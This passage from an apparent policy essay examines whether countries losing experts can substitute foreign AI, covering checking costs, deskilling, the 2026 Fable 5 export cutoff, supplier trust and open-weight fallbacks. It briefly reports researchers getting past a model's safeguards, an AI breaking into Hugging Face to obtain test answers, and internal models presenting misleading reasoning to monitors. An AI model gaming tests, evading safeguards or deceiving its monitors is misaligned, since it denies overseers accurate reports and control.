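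Training probably explains much of it. A developer can have a model attempt millions of programming problems and automatically reward it when the code passes its tests. Nobody has an equally reliable automatic test for a building design or a research plan. Mazeika and colleagues had people grade every project because automated systems could not yet do it. Training on open-ended work is therefore slower and more expensive, and the model may learn to produce work that gets high grades without being good.

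Cheap checking also helps after training, because a user can ask for several attempts and keep one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI succeeds on 41 percent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 93 percent. A user who cannot tell good work from bad has to pick one at random, so their chance of getting good work is still 41 percent. The 93 percent figure is too high because it assumes that the attempts fail independently, and in practice a model often repeats its mistakes. Still, the last few experts in a field can be worth far more than their own output, because they can make an unreliable AI fairly reliable by picking out its good work.

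A country could use a second AI as the checker. This works for many factual and technical errors, but Hong found a preference for AI output over better human work, which is a bad sign for anything that depends on taste or judgment. The errors are also becoming harder for people to notice. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He adds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple mistakes or invented facts. A non-specialist could catch an invented reference by looking it up, but may not see that a well-written plan answers the wrong question.

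Kapoor and his coauthors also argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, a country could suffer a shortage even in a profession that AI can largely replace. In medicine, for example, hospitals would need new procedures, courts would have to decide who is liable for an AI's mistakes, and patients would have to accept care from AI. If the doctors left within two years and these changes took ten, the country would go eight years without adequate medical care.

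### Hands-on practice

None of these tests required AI to keep a cell culture alive or operate on a patient. Mollick's definition of AGI leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored 19,000 tasks from an American government database of occupations on features that should make them easy or hard to automate, including how much tacit knowledge they need and how much data exists about them. By these scores, management, science and engineering are the most exposed to AI, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. The scores are based on a theory about what is difficult for machines, so they predict what AI will do but don't measure it.

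This suggests that a country could use AI to replace departing scientists more easily than departing mechanics, except for the scientists' laboratory work.

Robots may narrow this gap. Anthropic ran a simulated test of robot control and reported that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for the previous version. However, a simulation includes wet, fragile or misplaced objects only if a programmer has added them.

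AI is also getting better at learning from experience, which is how people acquire tacit knowledge. Epoch has models play a complicated board game repeatedly to see whether they improve. In July 2026, it saw little evidence that they did, but Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three models, including Fable 5.2, have since improved substantially over ten games. A board game gives clear, quick feedback, unlike a cell culture that dies for no obvious reason. But a model that learns from practice could pick up skills nobody has written down if someone gave it a robot and let it make mistakes.

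### Who will train the next experts?

The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring because it requires contact with a client, and the other tests here don't cover teaching either. This gap matters because a country can run short of experts without anyone emigrating. If AI does the work beginners used to do, employers hire fewer beginners, and fewer people gain the experience to become experts.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Organizations give this sort of job to new employees, who learn what the data mean by doing it.

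American enrollment figures are consistent with this concern. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. Over two years, undergraduate enrollment in the field fell 18 percent and graduate enrollment fell 27 percent, while total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly.

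These figures do not show that AI caused the decline. The field had been growing unusually fast, and some drop after a boom is normal. Stricter visa rules could explain part of the fall in graduate programs, which rely heavily on foreign students. Students may also be reacting to predictions about AI. If those predictions turn out to be wrong, the country could face a shortage of programmers that AI doesn't fill.

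A profession shrinks slowly when it takes in fewer new members. If careers last 40 years, it replaces about 2.5 percent of its members each year, so cutting the intake by 18 percent would shrink it by only about 4.5 percent after ten years. If it trained nobody, it would shrink by 2.5 percent a year, about as fast as the United States has lost the Chinese-educated researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.

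People already in the profession could also lose skill by relying on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop.

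In a controlled experiment reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice, but on a later exam without it they did 17 percent worse than classmates who had practiced without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The experiment measured whether students learned something new, which is different from whether experts forget an old skill.

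A Stanford review covered by Education Week in November 2026 found only 52 studies, out of 1,686 papers, that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The review doesn't show whether someone taught mainly by AI can become a surgeon or a research leader, which takes a decade or more.

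The damage seems to depend more on how people use AI than on whether they use it. A hospital can have young doctors make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, but this takes time, and the benefit may go to another hospital that later hires them. Each employer therefore has a reason to let AI do the beginners' work and hope that others will train the experts. A government can pay for training posts, as many already do for junior doctors. A restraining society that limits AI at work would need to fund fewer of these posts, because its employers would still need beginners to do the work.

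## Restrictions on access to foreign AI, and the experts a country still needs

Even if AI can do most of a departed expert's work, a country benefits only if it can obtain the AI, trust it and recognize bad advice. Access became less certain on June 12, 2026, when the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models and the company switched them off worldwide. Until then, the main evidence on losing AI suddenly came from a much milder case in Italy.

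### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Programmers in nearby countries could still use ChatGPT, so economists compared their output with that of Italian programmers before and after the ban began.

An early study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. But releases are rare, and three broader measures of the same people's activity showed no significant change.

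Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this estimate with one based on more than 36,000 users, and added Spain to the comparison. They looked at four working days before the ban and four after it, and found no significant effect on total output, although Italians resolved fewer bug reports and similar requests. Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their code. This may be because the ChatGPT of 2023 made mistakes that beginners missed.

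Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban. Google's index of searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose 52 points on the first working day. The number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9 percent higher over that week.

Four days may be too short to show the harm. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' output by 6.4 percent and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. In this study the less experienced programmers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

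The longer study is the better guide to a lasting cutoff, but even its figure is probably too low for a country that has lost its experts. Italian programmers could still write code themselves and use other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot. AI also does far more of a programmer's work now than it did in 2023.

### Cutoffs by suppliers and their governments

Italians could get around their own government's ban because OpenAI did not want to exclude them. A supplier that does want to exclude customers can check who owns a company and who pays the bill. In September 2025, Anthropic closed its services to any company more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever that company operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese firms had been gaining access through foreign subsidiaries, and that their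 government could force them to share data or help its intelligence services. A Chinese researcher can escape restrictions at home by moving to Singapore, but a majority Chinese-owned company there would still be denied Anthropic's services.

Friendly countries have lost access too. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos model mainly to American firms and government agencies, leaving European banks and governments unable to use it to test their defenses.

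The June cutoff went much further. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the general-use version of Anthropic's newest model, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department responded with export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The order applied to every foreign national, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so Americans lost access too.

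The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of a capability they could already get from a free model.

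Foreign customers had little legal warning. The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely does not count as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so it may collect data on users' citizenship. A future order could therefore affect only foreigners, and American customers would have less reason to press for its repeal.

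Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes renewed calls in Europe for AI under national control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that hosting an American service on French soil might help in negotiations but would not stop Washington from having it switched off. A second American supplier might not have helped much either, because in the same month OpenAI limited the first release of its own new model to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

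The order also gave foreign researchers in the United States a reason to leave, since their nationality could suddenly cost them access to the tools they work with. The French council sees this as an opportunity for European, Canadian and Asian laboratories to recruit them. It concedes that France is poorly placed to do so, because the country has few jobs for people who design or evaluate the most advanced models.

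### Models that stay inside the company

A country can also lack access to the best AI because the developer has not released it to anyone. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

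Neither company has announced an internal-only policy. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Anthropic already uses one unreleased model heavily for its own work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), though the company says making such exploratory models is routine.

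Mills reports a possible compromise in which companies keep their best models to themselves but sell products built on them for business, science or mathematics. A foreign hospital could then buy a diagnosis service without having access to the underlying model. Such a service might replace a departed radiologist quite well. The compromise would do less for a country that had lost the people who work on unusual problems, because the developer would decide which products were worth building.

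Internal-only models would also strengthen one cause of talent flight. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) write that staff at the leading companies use models months ahead of the public ones. They cite an OpenAI estimate that its median researcher gets 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labor. If the only way to use the best AI is to work for its developer, an ambitious scientist has a new reason to emigrate, and higher pay at home may not be enough to keep them.

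### Open-weight models as a fallback

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A country cut off from foreign AI could keep using its saved copy, much as scientists cut off from enemy research after 1914 kept their old journals.

The saved model will usually be somewhat worse than the one the country lost access to. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public models by some months, which can be a big gap when AI improves as fast as it did on the Remote Labor Index over the past year. If developers keep their strongest models internal, open-weight models are even further behind the best that exist.

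The country also needs enough chips to run a saved model. Suppose a hosted foreign model does 40 percent of the work that the country's departed engineers used to do, and a saved open-weight model could do 20 percent. Switching to the saved model after a cutoff then halves the AI's contribution instead of ending it. But if the country has only enough chips for the saved model to do half of that 20 percent, the contribution drops to 10 percent.

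Recent American policy has made AI models easier to get and advanced chips harder to get. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of some model weights, although King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that it exempted open-weight models. A new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, removes those controls on weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the same rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. A Malaysian company can therefore download any open-weight model but may need an American license to buy the chips to run it.

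Some countries cannot rely on renting chips abroad instead. Under the new rule, suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will sell large amounts of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from renting what they are not allowed to buy (BIS 2026). This part of the rule affects few restraining societies for now, but it shows that a government can withhold rented compute as well as chips and models.

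New open-weight models may also stop appearing. The French council reports growing distrust of them in Washington, including talks in Congress about a bill that could limit the sharing of weights. Chinese developers could decide to keep their best work secret, or their government could order them to. The supply would suffer further if American companies kept their models for internal use, because Chinese companies could not train on those models' answers. The council believes such training almost certainly helped them catch up. A country whose supply of new models stopped would keep the ones it had saved, but it would fall further behind every month.

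### Can a country trust a foreign supplier?

The best-documented dispute about trusting an AI supplier is between an American company and its own government. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which prevents defense contractors from using Claude on military contracts.

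The government argued that Anthropic could not be trusted because the company might withdraw its models at any time over its views on AI safety, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. It also argued that Anthropic could manipulate the models to undermine the military's use of classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic denies that it can control its models after deployment.

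In August 2026, a federal judge in California blocked one designation, ruling that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. HSF Kramer reported in November that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

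The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the California judge objected to the government's motive, while the appeals judges accepted its account of the risk. Neither ruling establishes that Anthropic ever sabotaged a model. The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," MeriTalk reports.

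If this reasoning is sound, it applies more strongly to a foreign customer. The Pentagon can sue Anthropic, inspect it or take its concerns to Congress, but a foreign ministry can do little of that. It also has to trust the supplier's government, which may be able to compel the company to act. Anthropic gave that reason for refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies, and the June order showed that Washington can give American companies instructions too.

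Even the US government has not treated trust as an absolute condition. It was trying to work out how to adopt Mythos while it defended the Pentagon's designation in court. A country that has lost its experts would also be tempted to use AI it did not fully trust. It would probably do best to accept foreign AI for work where it could tolerate a mistake or a loss of access, such as translating documents or designing ordinary buildings, and avoid it for military planning.

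A country can remove some of the danger by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The developer can no longer alter or withdraw the model, or see what the ministry asks it. But the developer could have built in a bias or a hidden weakness during training, and tests may miss a fault that appears only in response to a rare request. To look for such faults, the country needs people who know both AI and the subject the model is used for.

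### How many experts must stay

A restraining society needs some experts of its own to choose suppliers, check the AI's advice, enforce the restraint and negotiate with other countries. Nobody seems to have measured how many. A rough calculation treats some of these jobs as a fixed cost, since a small country needs a team to compare models or draft a treaty just as a large one does. Checking grows with the amount of work. The number of experts needed is then

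M = F + cN

where N is the number of experts whose work AI has taken over, F is the fixed team and c is the time it takes to check a piece of work as a share of the time it takes to do it.

Suppose F is 30 and c is 10 percent. A country that has replaced 20,000 experts with AI still needs 2,030 experts, or roughly one in ten. A country that has replaced 200 still needs 50, or one in four. Small countries therefore save proportionately less by importing AI, unless they share a team with their neighbors.

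The result depends heavily on c. The quick evaluations in the Remote Labor Index would put c below 1 percent, at which the larger country would need only about 160 experts. But those evaluators judged whether a client would be satisfied, which is easier than judging whether a bridge will stand.

People who check AI answers quickly can also miss many errors. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment in which ChatGPT answered 517 programming questions. It got 52 percent wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but readers have not improved in the same way. If an AI gave a ministry 10,000 answers a year and 3 percent were wrong, officials who missed 39 percent of the errors would act on about 117 wrong answers.

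Enforcement requires experts in the activity that the country has given up. Inspectors have to tell whether a data center is training a new model or only running an old one, or whether an experiment with a virus breaks the law. Foreign AI could help search the records, but if the law restricts AI development, the country would be relying on enforcement advice from a foreign company whose own business is developing AI. Negotiation raises a similar problem, since a government that uses an American company's servers to prepare for talks with Washington may reveal its position.

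Frazier and Chandar warn that this kind of expertise is disappearing even without emigration. AI companies are hiring professors and students away from universities, including the pair's own, Stanford and the University of Texas. Frazier and Chandar fear that society will lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the companies build. Both chose to stay in academia, so they have personal reasons for this view, and their article does not count how many people have left.

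A ban on AI development would close or drive out the companies that outbid universities and ministries for experts, and the employees who stayed in the country would need work. A government could hire some of them as inspectors or advisers, much as Italy's ENEA moved nuclear scientists to other research. They would be excellent at first, but after several years without access to the newest models, they would know less and less about what foreign developers were doing.

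These experts would be hard to replace because there are so few of them. If 50 experts each work for 40 years, the country needs about one new one a year, which is too few to fill a university course. It could send students abroad, where some would stay, or keep a larger research program in a permitted field close to the restricted one. The research program costs more than the formula suggests, because the country would employ researchers partly to preserve a supply of inspectors.

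### AI systems that check one another

A country might avoid most of this by asking several independent AI systems the same question and calling in a person only when their answers differ. People already depend on AI to oversee AI. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models, to get the answers to a test. According to the article, one researcher found afterward that AI agents produce too much activity for humans to monitor without AI's help.

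The method works very well if the systems really are independent. Suppose that each of three models misses 20 percent of errors. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same error only

0.2³ = 0.8%

of the time. But suppose that half of each model's failures come from blind spots that all three share. Then they miss at least 10 percent of errors together, and adding a fourth or a tenth model does not help.

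Models from different developers probably share blind spots, because developers train them on much of the same text. Checking an American model against a Chinese one would help a government guard against deliberate sabotage, since the two companies answer to rival governments. It would help less against unintended errors if, as the French council believes, the Chinese model was trained partly on American models' answers.

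The most capable models may also be the hardest to check. Mills' sources say some internal models hide their reasoning or present a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. An AI checker that judges another model by its stated reasoning could be misled too. It would be more reliable on work it can test directly, such as computer code.

Cross-checking could therefore reduce c a great deal in programming and mathematics but much less in policy or medicine. It would hardly reduce F. If three models give different answers about whether to approve a drug, someone has to settle the matter. Someone also has to decide how much risk the public should accept, even if the answers match.

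### When importing expertise defeats the purpose

Using foreign AI conflicts least with restraint when a society declines to build advanced AI but is willing to buy it. If the society wants to avoid accidents in its own laboratories or save electricity, importing AI does not interfere with that aim. If it objects to anyone building more powerful AI, buying AI helps fund what it opposes. It could reduce this problem by using open-weight models, which bring their developers less money, or by buying only from suppliers that accept limits on training.

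A society that refuses both to build and to use AI cannot import AI expertise without giving up its restraint, so it has to keep its human experts or attract others from abroad. In return, no foreign government can threaten to switch off its hospitals' AI. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued similarly about the June cutoff that Europe was better off without models whose safeguards were inadequate. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* objects that defenders need such models to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. This objection is strong against a society that has no AI, because foreign criminals would still use AI against it.

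If a foreign firm uses AI to design a medicine or a bridge, a restraining society must also decide whether buying it counts as using AI. Banning such purchases would cut the society off from much of world trade, but allowing them would let foreign AI do a growing share of its expert work.

For a society that has given up a single dangerous capability, the effect of importing AI depends on what the model can do. AI that only does the work of departed lawyers or engineers does not undermine a ban on making viruses more dangerous. But a general model may also have virology skills, and importing it could bring back the skill the ban was meant to remove. A supplier can block dangerous requests to a hosted model. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block some harmless cybersecurity requests to make sure they stop harmful ones, and a supplier could treat virology the same way. Enforcing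 the ban would then depend partly on a foreign company's filters.

An open-weight model protects the society against a cutoff, but sufficiently skilled users can remove its safeguards. The government could run the model only on its own machines and record how people use it, but people could still download the same model privately. The government would also need virologists to recognize dangerous requests in those records, so even a country that wants the skill to disappear has to keep a few people who understand it.
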